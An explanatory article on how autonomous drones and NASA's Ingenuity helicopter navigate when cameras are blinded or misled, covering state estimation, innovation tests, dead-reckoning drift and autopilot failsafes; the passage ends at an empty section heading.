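# How autonomous drones steer when their cameras are blinded or misled

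## From camera image to direction of flight

An autonomous drone is an unmanned aircraft that sets its own direction of flight from sensor readings. Most small ones are multicopters, which use several rotors to stay up and move sideways by tilting, so that part of the thrust pushes them along. Companies fly them to inspect infrastructure, survey land, deliver parcels and watch over sites. Cameras suit this work because they are light and cheap and collect a lot of information at once.

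A drone is blinded when a sensor delivers no usable data, for example because a lens cap covers the camera. Its software can in principle notice this. A drone is misled when a sensor delivers plausible but wrong data, and its software may keep steering by them. For example, a lorry that fills the picture and rolls slowly to the left can mislead a drone, because the image changes much as it would if the drone were moving to the right. How much harm either fault does depends on the steps that turn an image into motor speeds.

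### The control chain

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual equipment of a small drone. An onboard computer processes data and runs the flight logic, and a flight controller keeps the aircraft stable and on its planned path. The drone also carries a satellite receiver, cameras, sometimes lidar (a laser rangefinder that scans its surroundings), a radio, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, can also run with the flight controller alone.

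Suppose a drone hovers beside a fence with its nose to the north, and its next waypoint lies 20 metres north. The camera takes an image, and software compares it with earlier images to work out how the drone has moved. The result goes to the state estimator, the software that combines all the sensor readings into one estimate of position, velocity and attitude (the drone's tilt and heading). In PX4 this is an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that alternates prediction with correction. The filter first predicts the drone's state from the IMU. When another sensor's reading z arrives, the filter subtracts the reading ẑ that it had predicted. The difference, ν = z − ẑ, is the innovation, and the estimate moves by a share of it:

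new estimate = prediction + K·ν

The gain K is large when the filter is set to treat the sensor as precise and the prediction as uncertain. If the innovation exceeds a set number of standard deviations, the filter discards the reading.

Next, a route planner supplies the point to aim for. In drones that avoid obstacles, it also bends the path around those the cameras have detected. The outer loop turns that target into a movement. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show this loop as two controllers in series. The first multiplies the position error by a constant to get a desired velocity, which it caps. The second calculates an acceleration from the difference between the desired and estimated velocities, and the software converts this into a tilt and a total thrust. A forward acceleration of 2 m/s² requires a tilt of about 12 degrees, from tan θ = a/g.

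The inner loop then tilts the drone to that angle. It compares the target attitude with the estimated one, calculates a target rate of rotation, and checks that rate against the gyroscope readings. Finally, the mixer software converts the result into commands for individual motors. The rear rotors speed up, the front ones slow down, the nose dips and the drone moves north. The whole process repeats many times a second, but its parts run at different rates. Most IMU drivers in PX4 sample at 1,000 Hz and publish at 250 Hz, while the route planner runs considerably slower.

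Engineers draw the line between the loops in slightly different places. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of drones that follow people, counts image processing and path planning as part of the outer loop. Either way, the outer loop decides where the drone flies, and the inner loop keeps it stable.

The inner loop has no information about the waypoint. Suppose the drone should hover, but the state estimate falsely shows it drifting left at 1 m/s. The outer loop requests movement to the right until the estimated velocity is zero, at which point the drone is actually moving right at 1 m/s. The motors have carried out every command correctly. The drone leans just enough to balance air resistance, and in a breeze of the same speed and direction it would be level. The IMU alone cannot detect the error, since accelerometers and gyroscopes give the same readings in steady straight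 flight as at rest.

### Heading and course

A drone's heading is the direction its nose points, and its course is the direction it moves over the ground. In an aeroplane, any difference between the two is usually due to wind, but a multicopter can also fly sideways or backwards, or circle a building with its nose towards the wall. Faessler, Franchi and Scaramuzza (2017) proved in *Differential Flatness of Quadrotor Dynamics Subject to Rotor Drag* that a four-rotor drone with a simple model of rotor drag is "differentially flat" in position and heading. This means an engineer can choose a smooth path and a heading separately, then compute the tilts and thrusts the flight needs from those two and how fast they change.

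Heading still matters to course, because the drone tilts relative to its own body. As MathWorks' *Position Tracking for X-Configuration Quadcopter* explains, the same pitch or roll moves the aircraft in a different direction over the ground depending on its yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis. The controller therefore has to rotate the position error into the drone's own frame. With an error of N metres north and E metres east, and a heading ψ clockwise from north:

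forward = N·cos ψ + E·sin ψ

right = −N·sin ψ + E·cos ψ

If the estimate of ψ is wrong by 30 degrees, the drone by the fence sets off 30 degrees to one side of its waypoint. As long as the drone still has a satellite position fix, the outer loop keeps correcting and the path curves in towards the waypoint. In this simplified picture, if the error exceeds 90 degrees, every correction pushes the drone farther away. To guard against a bad compass, PX4 computes a backup heading from satellite velocity and IMU data. If a bad compass causes navigation to fail after take-off, PX4 resets its main estimate to this backup.

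### Four uses of a camera

Estimating the drone's own motion is the least visible of the four. The simplest method uses optical flow, the apparent motion of the image across the camera. For a camera pointing down at flat ground, speed is roughly height times the angular rate of the image, after the software subtracts the drone's rotation. At a height of 4 metres, an image moving at 0.5 radians per second means the drone is flying at roughly 2 m/s. If the height reading is twice the true height, the speed estimate also doubles, which is probably why PX4 uses optical flow only together with valid range-finder data.

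Visual-inertial odometry also estimates position and attitude. It follows many distinct points from frame to frame and combines their movement with readings from the accelerometers and gyroscopes. Martiros (2020), then head of autonomy at Skydio, described such a system in *Tackling Extreme Visual Conditions for Autonomous UAVs In the Wild*. It runs on the Skydio 2, a consumer drone with six navigation cameras, and re-estimates the properties of the lenses in flight because environmental conditions change them. To handle scenes in which all the nearby points are moving, Skydio checked the points against the inertial measurements, weighed the uncertainty of the visual estimate against that of satellite positioning, and used information about what kind of object was in view.

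Cameras also detect obstacles. Two cameras a known distance B apart record the same object at slightly different places in their images. The shift d between those places gives the object's distance, Z = f·B/d, where f is the focal length. The software must match the same point in both images, which is hard on a blank wall, a thin branch or a reflective surface. Martiros explained that designers cannot simply make the detector more sensitive, because a missed obstacle can cause a crash but a false one makes the drone fly erratically.

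To follow a person, a drone's software draws a box around them in each camera frame, and the drone moves to keep the box centred and the same size. An error in the box can send the drone to the wrong place even when its estimate of its own position and motion is accurate.

Finally, a neural network can steer the drone directly, replacing the explicit map and route. A historical example is *DroNet* (Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues, 2018), a small network trained to fly a drone along city streets. From a single 200 by 200 pixel greyscale image, it computes a steering value s between −1 and 1 and a collision probability p between 0 and 1.

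Teaching a drone among pedestrians would have been dangerous, so the team took its training images from cars and a bicycle. Steering came from a public collection of car-driving images with the driver's steering angles. For collisions the researchers mounted a camera on a bicycle's handlebars, rode towards obstacles, and labelled about 32,000 frames by hand as far from a collision or very close to one. In flight, two short formulas turned the outputs into a forward speed v and a yaw angle θ:

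v(new) = 0.3·v(old) + 0.7·(1 − p)·V_max

θ(new) = 0.5·θ(old) + 0.5·(π/2)·s

The averaging smooths the flight without making it sluggish. If p jumps from 0 to 1 while the drone is flying at full speed, the commanded speed falls to 30 per cent of the maximum after one image and 9 per cent after two. The network processed 20 images a second.

On a route with two curves of about 60 degrees, the drone steered by DroNet covered 245 metres on average before it stopped or collided. A rival method that flew towards the lowest collision probability covered 75 metres there, but did slightly better than DroNet in an indoor corridor, 31 metres to 27. Loquercio and colleagues found that DroNet steered mainly by line-like patterns in the image, such as the edges of a road. This explains its good results in corridors and its failure in a forest with no visible path. At intersections and in open spaces, the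 drone usually flew in a random direction, and the researchers had no direct way to give it a destination.

DroNet also has no output that means "this image is unusable". It returns a steering value and a collision probability for a picture of fog just as it does for a street, and since the drone flies where its nose points, a wrong steering value sends it off course. The researchers proposed adding a measure of uncertainty so that the drone could switch to a safety mode. A University of Zurich press release listed surveillance among the possible uses but included the team's warning against exaggerated expectations. The original system sent its images to a laptop. *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) moved the network on board a nano-drone, and *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment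 of DNNs* (2026) still builds on it.

### What the other sensors add

Many drones could fly without a camera. PX4's *Basic Concepts* lists a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer as the minimum sensors, plus a source of global position for the automatic modes. The gyroscope measures rotation and the accelerometer measures the forces on the airframe, both fast enough to stabilise flight. The compass gives heading. The barometer measures air pressure, which is used to estimate height, but its reading drifts with weather and temperature. Lidar measures distances with its own light, so it works in the dark.

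Satellite positioning is the only one of these that gives the drone's position on Earth. By default, PX4 requires at least six satellites and a horizontal error estimate below 3 metres, sustained for 10 seconds, before it uses the signal. According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small drones rely on satellite positioning as their sole navigation source for following waypoints, respecting geofences (software boundaries the drone must not cross) and returning home. If its camera fails, such a drone can no longer detect obstacles but can still determine its position. Camera failure is far more serious indoors, under a bridge, or anywhere else the satellite signal is poor.

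### Five forms of bad input

The simplest failure is a lack of data, which happens when the camera fails, the lens is covered or the scene is too dark to yield an image. The drone is then blinded, but its software can detect the problem because nothing usable arrives. Data can also arrive late. If a drone is flying at 10 m/s and its software uses an image that is 0.2 seconds old, the image was taken 2 metres back. PX4's filter handles known delays by running slightly in the past, so that it can compare each reading with the prediction for the moment the reading was taken. If the delay setting or timestamp is wrong, the filter uses the prediction for the wrong moment, and even a perfectly good image misleads the drone.

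Noisy data, such as images with grain or slight blur, scatter around the true value. A filter averages out much of this scatter if its noise settings are realistic. If the scatter is large enough to hide the signal, the drone is effectively blinded.

Wrong data that a sensor reports as reliable are harder to handle. The innovation test can catch a sudden jump, but an error that grows slowly may pass, because each accepted reading shifts the estimate toward the error. Even rejected readings can eventually change the estimate. If the range finder is PX4's active source of height and disagrees with the prediction for 5 seconds, the estimator resets its height to match the range finder. PX4 can also run several filters in parallel on different sensors and pick the most consistent one, but the comparison covers IMUs and compasses, not cameras. According to PX4, a single filter protects against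 faults such as lost data, but not against seriously inaccurate data.

A missed object misleads the drone without affecting its state estimate. Position, velocity and attitude may all be correct, and every innovation may be small, but the planned path may still run through a wire that the obstacle detector missed, because the software treats that space as free.

Software can sometimes detect misleading camera input and discard it, which is better than steering by it. Dirt on a lens, for example, causes false matches between images. Martiros described how Skydio's software looked for parts of the image that kept matching badly whatever the background, and then ignored them. The drone kept flying with a smaller field of view and warned the user. If the dirt covered much of a camera, the software told the pilot to land quickly.

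### What is different about a patrol

A drone on security patrol repeats a route, often at night. In the dark, its cameras must use longer exposures, which blur the image, or amplify the signal, which adds grain. Floodlights and headlamps also cause glare. Because the route repeats, an operator can learn where the cameras work poorly, but a lamp or a blank wall can cause the same error every night, and an outsider can learn the timetable.

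Drones on patrol fly near people, some of whom may want them to fail. Xie and colleagues list security surveillance, border control and police work among the uses of tracking drones, and note that people may want to defeat one for criminal reasons or for legitimate ones, such as escaping a stalker. This makes patrol harder to assess than a job like crop surveying. Estimates of how often sensors fail by accident are little help in predicting deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst moment.

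The pilot is usually somewhere else and may supervise several drones, with only moments for each. The radio or cellular link can also fail, in which case the drone hovers, returns or lands, depending on its settings. Adding drones does not necessarily improve safety, because fog over a site degrades all their cameras at once, a common-cause failure, and they may all need the same pilot in the same minute.

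## A patrol drone that loses its cameras

In this example, a drone is patrolling an industrial fence at night, 30 metres up and at 5 m/s, along a route it has flown many times, when its cameras stop producing usable images. It can still navigate by satellite in the open, but where the route passes under a motorway bridge, the cameras may be its only outside reference.

### The first seconds

The cause of the failure affects how quickly the cameras fail, how many fail, and whether they can recover during the flight. A floodlight can blind cameras from one frame to the next, but usually only those that face it. Fog reduces contrast in every camera over seconds or minutes. It hides distant things first, so the software may still track the ground below when it can no longer detect a mast ahead. A drone that flies into darkness beyond the lit part of the site can fly back into the light. A dirty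 lens usually stays dirty until somebody cleans it.

A drone that loses its cameras in the open seems to fly much as before. The software finds too few matching points between images and stops sending visual updates to the state estimator, but satellite readings keep arriving and the outer loop keeps flying the drone towards its next waypoint. The drone loses little accuracy. DJI makes the Dock 3, a box where a drone takes off and lands with nobody on site. The company specifies a horizontal hovering accuracy of 0.3 metres with vision and 0.5 metres with ordinary satellite positioning, in calm or light wind. The figure is 0.1 metres with RTK, which improves the satellite fix using corrections from a reference station.

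A patrol drone that loses its cameras can no longer detect obstacles. The automatic responses in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* cover low batteries, lost radio links, strong wind, lost position and much else, but none responds specifically to lost obstacle detection. The closest one applies when a separate computer sends the movement commands. If that computer's link drops, PX4 switches to another flight mode, but it does not do so if the computer keeps sending commands based on blank images.

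The manufacturer or operator therefore has to decide whether a blinded drone slows down. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it can stop from 5 m/s in about 4 metres (v²/2a). If it flies on, it is safe only if the route is as clear as it was the night before, and somebody may have put up scaffolding since then.

Under the bridge, the drone's remaining sensors can keep it level and at roughly the right height and heading, but none of them measures its horizontal position or its speed over the ground.

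### How fast dead reckoning drifts

The state estimator now has to work out position from past motion alone, which is dead reckoning. It adds up acceleration to get velocity, and velocity to get position. The weak point is attitude. In a hover, the accelerometers measure the upward force that balances gravity, g = 9.8 m/s², and the software has to know which way is up to separate this from real sideways acceleration. If the estimated attitude is wrong by an angle ε, a small part of g appears as horizontal acceleration:

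a = g·sin ε

If the error stays constant for t seconds, the position estimate is wrong by

d = ½·g·sin ε·t²

| Tilt error | After 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.9 m | 7.7 m | 31 m |
| 0.5° | 4.3 m | 38 m | 154 m |
| 1° | 8.6 m | 77 m | 308 m |

A tilt of half a degree is hard to see by eye, and it produces an acceleration of 0.086 m/s², less than one per cent of gravity. But the resulting position error grows with the square of time, so the second half-minute adds three times as much error as the first.

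If the drone is set to hover, this error in the estimate becomes real movement. The outer loop tilts the drone until the estimated acceleration is zero, and the true acceleration is then 0.086 m/s² in the direction opposite to the error. Air resistance doesn't limit the drift, because the accelerometers also register drag and the outer loop tilts the drone to counter it, as it would in a gust. After 30 seconds the drone is moving at about 2.6 m/s while its estimate shows it standing still.

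The filter keeps the tilt error small while it receives position readings. The *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* for ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot, explains that satellite position readings can also correct velocity, angles and gyroscope bias. This works because the filter tracks how errors in these quantities are related. The corrections stop after the last reading, and any remaining gyroscope bias b then makes the tilt error itself grow. This adds a displacement of g·b·t³/6 after t seconds, with b in radians per second. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second adds about 8 metres in 30 seconds and 62 metres in 60.

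A reply in manavgandhi17's forum thread *Dead Reckoning Stops Early Due to EKF Failsafe* puts the practical limit for dead reckoning at about 30 seconds and describes the growth in error after that as exponential. The growth is actually quadratic or cubic, but the limit is about right, because by 30 seconds a half-degree error has put the drone off course by more than the width of most roads.

Estimating the wind can slow the drift. Drag on a multicopter increases with its speed through the air, so the filter can estimate airspeed from the accelerometers and combine it with its earlier wind estimate to get ground speed. PX4 can optionally estimate wind from drag. With this method, the position error grows roughly in proportion to time. If the wind estimate is wrong by 1 m/s, the position estimate is off by 30 metres after 30 seconds, little better than in the half-degree case. After a minute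 it is off by 60 metres rather than 154. Wind around buildings and under bridges changes over short distances, so an estimate from the open part of the route may not hold there.

In *Borrowed Eyes*, Lorite Mora, Arapis and Faíña (2026) measured blind drift directly, over much shorter gaps. Their 37-gram nano-drone had no camera of its own. A four-legged robot watched it through a camera mounted on the robot's arm, calculated the drone's position about 20 times a second and sent the result by radio. A motion-capture system of fixed laboratory cameras recorded the drone's actual position.

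In some of the flights, a person walked between the robot and the drone. This blocked the view for more than half a second 36 times, and the longest gap lasted 2.78 seconds. During the gaps the drone drifted at about 0.14 m/s. Its true drift reached 0.50 metres, but its own filter registered only 0.08 metres of that. If the half-metre drift happened during the longest gap, a constant tilt error of about three-quarters of a degree would explain it, as would a small velocity error when the view was lost.

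The robot found the drone again after every gap, in the first image with a clear view. It helped that 64 per cent of the drift ran along the camera's line of sight, which kept the drone near the middle of the picture. The median correction on recovery was 0.16 metres.

These results are encouraging for a patrol drone blinded by glare for two seconds, but they don't show how it would cope with 30 seconds of fog. The researchers flew a tiny aircraft in a laboratory, with an outside observer, and had set motion capture to take over after 4.0 seconds without a position. A second timer would have landed the drone if no source had provided a position for 4.5 seconds.

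### What the innovation test can catch

Fog or a dirty lens may also leave the software with something that still resembles a measurement. The estimator's main defence is the innovation test. A half-metre gap between reading and prediction is alarming from a precise sensor and unremarkable from a poor one, so the filter compares the innovation ν with the scatter it expects. If σp is the uncertainty of the predicted position and σm that of the measurement, the expected scatter is

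σ = √(σp² + σm²)

and the test ratio is

r = |ν| / (k·σ)

where k, the gate, is the number of standard deviations the engineer allows. The filter uses a reading if r is below 1 and rejects it if r is above 1. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, values under 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors.

If σp is 0.2 metres, σm is 0.6 metres and the gate is 5, the limit is about 3.2 metres, so a camera reading that jumps by 5 metres fails the test.

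Suppose the drone is hovering and floodlit mist drifts slowly across the picture, so that the visual position slides east at 0.2 m/s, or 2 centimetres per reading at ten readings a second. For a directly measured position, the filter's gain is K = σp²/σ², here 0.1, so each reading closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the visual position. This gap, the innovation, settles at 20 centimetres, because a tenth of it then equals the 2 centimetres that each reading adds. The resulting test ratio is about 0.06, well inside the normal range. After a minute the estimate is wrong by nearly 12 metres to the east, and the outer loop, correcting for this false drift, has flown the drone nearly 12 metres west.

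In this simplified filter, a false drift would have to exceed about 3 m/s to fail the test. A real filter also tracks velocity and may catch a false motion that starts abruptly. But its predictions depend on readings it has already accepted, so the test measures how well the data agree with one another. An independent source can expose the drift. In the open, the satellite readings would disagree with the camera's, and one or the other would start to fail the test, but under the bridge the filter has no independent readings to compare with the camera's.

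Blindness also weakens the test, because σp grows while the drone coasts, as it should, and the limit grows with it. If σp has reached 4 metres after ten blind seconds, the same gate accepts a reading 20 metres from the prediction, and K has risen to 0.98, so the first reading after the gap moves the estimate almost all the way to itself. This lets the drone recover at once if the reading is right, as the nano-drone did, but if the reading comes from a false match in the fog, the prediction does very little to limit the error.

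The test can also reject correct readings when the prediction is wrong. Autopilots therefore limit how long a rejection can last. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the autopilot's filter resets its position and velocity to the satellite readings if the disagreement continues, usually after about 7 seconds. This corrects an estimate that has drifted, but it also makes the filter accept a false satellite reading that lasts long enough. Operators can make the filter ignore larger satellite errors, but then errors from the IMU and compass can also grow larger before the filter corrects them.

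Lorite Mora and colleagues strongly preferred leaving the drone without data to risking misleading it. Their software checked that enough depth points supported each distance estimate, that the drone did not appear to have moved faster than 0.8 m/s, and that its apparent size matched its distance. If any check failed, the robot sent nothing and the drone coasted.

The team put a stepladder 0.6 metres from the robot's camera and flew the drone behind it. With a loose size check, the software mistook the distance to a ladder rail for the distance to the drone. The error pulled the drone 0.68 metres off course, and the safety system had to take over. When the team tightened the check and flew again, the drone was blind for 31.5 of 65 seconds, in separate gaps, but it finished the route and never strayed more than 0.45 metres from it. Across all the recorded frames, the tighter check removed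 43 of 89 such false distances, along with 0.35 per cent of the good frames, so rejecting doubtful measurements reduces the problem without removing it.

### When the autopilot stops trusting its position

PX4 declares the position estimate invalid when too much time has passed since the last usable reading of horizontal position or speed, or when a hovering drone's estimated position error exceeds a set limit. Satellite receivers, optical flow and visual-inertial odometry can all supply these readings, so losing the cameras in the open does not invalidate the estimate. Under the bridge, the time limit runs from the last visual reading.

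When the estimate becomes invalid on an autonomous flight, PX4 tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it can't, it tries to make a controlled landing, which requires only a local position (relative to a local starting point). If it has no position at all, it uses a fallback mode called Descend. PX4's *Descend Mode (Multicopter)* explains that the drone keeps its attitude and loses height but does not control its horizontal position, so it drifts with the wind. A pilot who is paying attention to that drone can take over at any time by switching to a manual mode.

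ArduPilot's basic failsafe uses test ratios for compass, position and velocity. If any two exceed a threshold for one second during an autonomous flight, the drone lands by default. In a real example from ArduPilot, interference, probably from a radio tower, corrupted the satellite readings. The position and velocity ratios rose above 0.8, and the drone soon switched to landing. A higher threshold lets a drone with bad data fly farther before landing, while a lower one can cause a landing during a sharp but harmless manoeuvre. The slow drift in the mist would not trigger this failsafe at any sensible setting, because its ratios stay near zero.

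ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* also describes a way for a drone to return home without a position source. The drone flies normally for 7 to 10 seconds after it loses satellite positioning, then heads home by dead reckoning, and lands if it has not arrived within a set time. At 5 m/s, it travels 35 to 50 metres before turning back, enough to pass under many bridges and regain the signal. Once it starts to return, it continues even if the signal comes back.

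PX4 has an experimental "dead-reckoning mode" that keeps a mission going through a satellite outage. Despite its name, the mode needs another source of position or velocity, such as optical flow or visual-inertial odometry. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight* recommends it for flights under bridges or into buildings, and warns that the drone may jerk when satellite readings return if its estimate has drifted. The patrol drone's backup for satellite positioning is its cameras, so if fog has already blinded them, the mode has no other source to use.

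The table below compares the patrol drone's possible responses at 30 metres. The assumed values are a wind of 5 m/s, a descent at 1 m/s and a constant tilt error of half a degree.

| Response | With satellite positioning | With inertial sensors only |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Stays within about half a metre | Drifts 38 m in 30 s |
| Return home | Arrives, but cannot avoid obstacles | Is 38 m off its path after 30 s |
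| Land under position control | Comes down close to the chosen spot | Touches down about 38 m away |
| Descend without position control | Unnecessary | Touches down up to 150 m downwind |
| Cut power in forward flight | Hits the ground about 12 m ahead at 24 m/s | The same |

Hovering suits a short interruption such as glare, as long as the drone has a satellite fix. By default, PX4 holds position for a set time before most failsafe actions, so that someone can notice and intervene. In fog, waiting drains the battery and may not help. The drone can instead return to base, but it cannot detect obstacles while blinded, so the operator needs to have set a return height above everything on the route.

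Landing is the fastest way to end the flight without letting the drone fall. *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection*, from the open-source autopilot INAV, assumes that a pilot may have no control during automatic flight, and treats landing as the safest action once the position has been invalid for two seconds. Because the drone lands on whatever is below it, this default is reasonable over a field but poor over a road.

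The difference between 38 and 150 metres in the table is a reason to land early. Unlike Descend, a controlled landing on dead reckoning resists the wind. With a constant tilt error ε and a wind speed w, the drone drifts less on dead reckoning than in Descend until t = 2w/(g·sin ε). For half a degree, that is nearly two minutes in a 5 m/s wind but only 23 seconds in a 1 m/s breeze. The drone cannot measure its tilt error while it is blind, which is a good reason for autopilots to put a time limit on dead reckoning. But if the drone keeps flying its route during the first seconds, while dead reckoning is still reliable, its descent will be less accurate.

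Cutting power keeps the drone close to where it failed but makes the impact far worse. A 2-kilogram drone falling from 30 metres hits the ground with almost 590 joules, ignoring air resistance. The same drone sinking at 1 m/s and drifting at 5 m/s hits with about 26 joules, although its propellers are still turning. The fall might still be the better choice over an empty yard beside a motorway, because a drifting drone could reach the traffic, but it is the worst choice above people. PX4's development version lets operators replace Descend with flight termination, an option meant for drones that carry a parachute.

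Software can also cut a drone's power when it shouldn't. In the PX4 forum thread *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, a user whose drone had lost power this way asked why the autopilot needed a barometer for a failsafe landing. A developer replied that Descend mode no longer requires a valid altitude estimate from version 1.16 onwards. In another thread, *I tested the Dead Reckoning Failsafe project today*, an ArduPilot user switched off satellite positioning in flight and expected the drone to head home, but the ordinary failsafe took over after about eight seconds. The user traced the problem to the settings for a dual-antenna satellite compass. After the user changed them, the drone could estimate the wind. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that an operator should test a fallback on the actual aircraft, over empty ground, before relying on it at night.

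### Limits in the manuals

Makers of patrol drones publish conditions in which the cameras do not work properly, and a drone on night patrol encounters several of them. The Skydio X10 can carry a pair of lamps called NightSense. Skydio says they light the area above and below the drone, in visible light or infrared, so that it can navigate visually and avoid obstacles in the dark.

Skydio's *How to fly Skydio X10 at night* gives a top speed of 8 m/s with NightSense on. Without NightSense, the drone can fly at up to 20 m/s in the low-light setting, but obstacle avoidance is off. If the drone braked at 3 m/s², it would need about 11 metres to stop from 8 m/s and 67 metres from 20 m/s. The faster setting is safe only if the pilot knows the airspace is clear.

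According to the same instructions, the X10 enters Attitude Mode if satellite positioning fails and there is too little light for visual-inertial odometry. The drone then stays level, but the pilot has to correct its drift by hand. With software up to version 31.9, the drone made an emergency landing when it lost satellite positioning in its night setting. The newer behaviour gives the pilot more control but requires skill. For the docked version, which a remote pilot flies through a web browser, Skydio (2026) lists the loss of both positioning methods under "Emergency Landing".

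Skydio warns pilots against brightening the launch area with car headlights or other lamps, because the drone may misjudge the surrounding light and switch to Attitude Mode soon after take-off. A bright lamp installed beside a launch site to help the cameras could have the same effect.

The dock manual's procedure for rain or snow at night is to disable NightSense, probably because drops and flakes close to the lens reflect the light from its lamps. The X10 then patrols without obstacle avoidance.

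Surfaces matter as much as light. Skydio (2024) advises caution around still water, mirrors, thin branches, utility lines and chain-link fencing, which is a problem for a drone that has to patrol a fence. CHIRP, a British programme for confidential safety reports, reviewed a case involving a drone low over water and quoted the manual's warnings about ground of a single colour or without clear texture, highly reflective surfaces, and water or transparent surfaces. CHIRP's board thought it would have been better to turn off the downward vision system while hovering so low. Turning it off only blinds the drone, whereas moving water can mislead it if the camera stays on. Smooth ground has the same effect as a blank wall, and Martian sand had this effect on NASA's Ingenuity helicopter.

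The downward vision system on DJI's docked drones also has a height limit. It holds position when satellite signals are weak or absent, and works best between 0.5 and 30 metres, according to the Dock 2 manual (DJI, 2023). A patrol at 50 metres is above that range, even in good light. The horizontal and upward cameras work best with adequate lighting and clearly marked or textured obstacles.

A high route clears trees, wires and scaffolding, which matters most when the drone cannot detect them. But it also takes the cameras farther from the visual detail they need, and at high altitude the X10 relies on satellite positioning even with NightSense on. Skydio's night checklist advises pilots to stay within range of visual features and ambient light. An operator can reasonably fly high where satellite reception is good and low where it is poor, but has to choose when planning the route, because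 a drone that has just lost both its cameras and satellite positioning has no good way to choose.

### Cameras for the dark

For night flights, a drone can carry lamps or use a different type of camera, called an event camera. An ordinary camera collects light for a set time and then delivers a whole picture, which blurs when the exposure is long. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and sends a timestamped signal whenever the brightness at that point changes by a certain amount.

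*Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors* (Sun, Cioffi and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary cameras with event cameras on a four-rotor drone that had lost one rotor. Such a drone can stay in the air, but it spins at more than 20 radians per second, or over three turns a second. An ordinary camera with a 10-millisecond exposure turns more than 11 degrees while it takes a single picture. Earlier controllers had handled the spin with the help of satellite positioning or motion capture. The researchers controlled the damaged drone's position using only its own sensors, which they believed nobody had done before.

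In the experiment, the event camera had the advantage especially in low light, because it handles a wide range of brightness and records changes very quickly. The same properties should help a patrol drone that flies from a floodlit gate into a dark yard, although an undamaged patrol drone rotates far more slowly than the experimental one and has less blur to overcome. An event camera still needs some light and contrast, so it helps little in thick fog or with a muddy lens.

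## NASA's Ingenuity: late images and featureless ground

Ingenuity was a 1.8-kilogram helicopter that flew on Mars from April 2021 to January 2024. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it for up to five test flights in 30 days, and it made 72. On Flight 6, its navigation camera took good pictures, but the software had the wrong times for them. The helicopter survived that failure. On Flight 72, the software found too little to track in the camera's images of bare sand, and the helicopter never flew again.

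Mars has no navigation satellites, and its magnetic field is no use for a compass, so Ingenuity always faced the same problem as the patrol drone under the bridge. *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) describes a Kalman filter that combined data from an IMU, a laser altimeter and a downward-looking camera. The altimeter measured only height, so only the camera could correct errors in horizontal speed or position. Messages to Mars take at least five minutes, so no pilot could step in. The team sent a flight plan in advance, and on each leg the helicopter adjusted its height, turned to its heading and flew to the next waypoint.

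### Flight 6: good images with the wrong time

The plan for 22 May 2021 was for Ingenuity to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres south-west at 4 m/s, move 15 metres south while photographing the ground to the west, then fly 50 metres north-east and land. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*, the team expected the flight to last 140 seconds and end at an airfield the helicopter had never seen.

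NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains how Ingenuity navigated. The control system adjusted the rotors 500 times a second, using motion estimates from the inertial measurement unit (IMU). Dead reckoning from the IMU drifts, so a camera took 30 pictures a second to help correct the estimates. The software used each picture's timestamp to predict where rocks, sand ripples and other features from recent pictures should appear in it. It then used the difference between where it expected the features and where they appeared (the innovation) to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

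About 54 seconds into the flight, one picture was lost between the camera and the navigation software, and every picture after it arrived with the wrong timestamp. The loss alone would hardly have mattered, because the next picture was due a thirtieth of a second later.

Grip's account gives no size for the timing error. If each picture simply received its neighbour's timestamp, the error would be a thirtieth of a second, or 13 centimetres of travel at 4 m/s. A rounder figure of 0.1 seconds makes the effect easier to follow:

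position error = speed × timing error = 4 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.4 m

If an image's timestamp is 0.1 seconds too late, the filter predicts the view from where the helicopter is at that later time, but the camera took the picture 0.4 metres farther back. The features therefore don't appear where the filter predicted, and it moves its correct position estimate backwards to match. The filter in the earlier patrol drone example accepted any reading within about 3.2 metres of its prediction, so an innovation test would probably not detect this error.

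If the helicopter then flew on at a constant speed and attitude, the delay would do limited harm. All the newer pictures would be late by the same amount, so comparing them would still give the correct speed. Whenever the helicopter tilts, however, the gyroscopes register the rotation immediately, while it appears in the mistimed pictures at a different moment. If the nose drops at 20 degrees per second, a timing error of 0.1 seconds produces a mismatch of 2 degrees. From a height of 10 metres, features 2 degrees out of place look much like a sideways movement of 35 centimetres. The filter corrects for this apparent movement, the outer loop tilts the helicopter in response, and the new tilt causes another mismatch.

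This is how a timing error can turn into an oscillation. A correction that arrives late may push the aircraft in a direction that was right a moment ago. Engineers express the lateness as a share of the oscillation's full cycle of 360 degrees:

phase lag = 360° × delay / period

For a swing that takes 2 seconds, a delay of 0.1 seconds is a lag of 18 degrees. Every control loop already has some lag, and if the total grows too large, the corrections amplify the swing instead of damping it. The stability margin is the extra lag or other error that the loop can tolerate before this happens. In this example, a margin of 45 degrees would allow a quarter of a second of extra delay. These numbers are illustrative, but Grip attributed Ingenuity's survival to this kind of margin. The team had designed the control system to remain stable despite significant errors, including errors in timing.

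The oscillations continued until just before landing. Onboard sensors recorded roll and pitch swings of more than 20 degrees, large control inputs and spikes in power consumption. In Martian gravity, about 3.7 m/s², a 20-degree tilt accelerates the helicopter sideways at roughly 1.3 m/s². In one second, that changes its velocity by about a third of its planned cruising speed of 4 m/s. The rotors, actuators and power system had enough spare capacity to cope, and Ingenuity landed within about 5 metres of its intended spot.

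### Ignoring the camera near the ground

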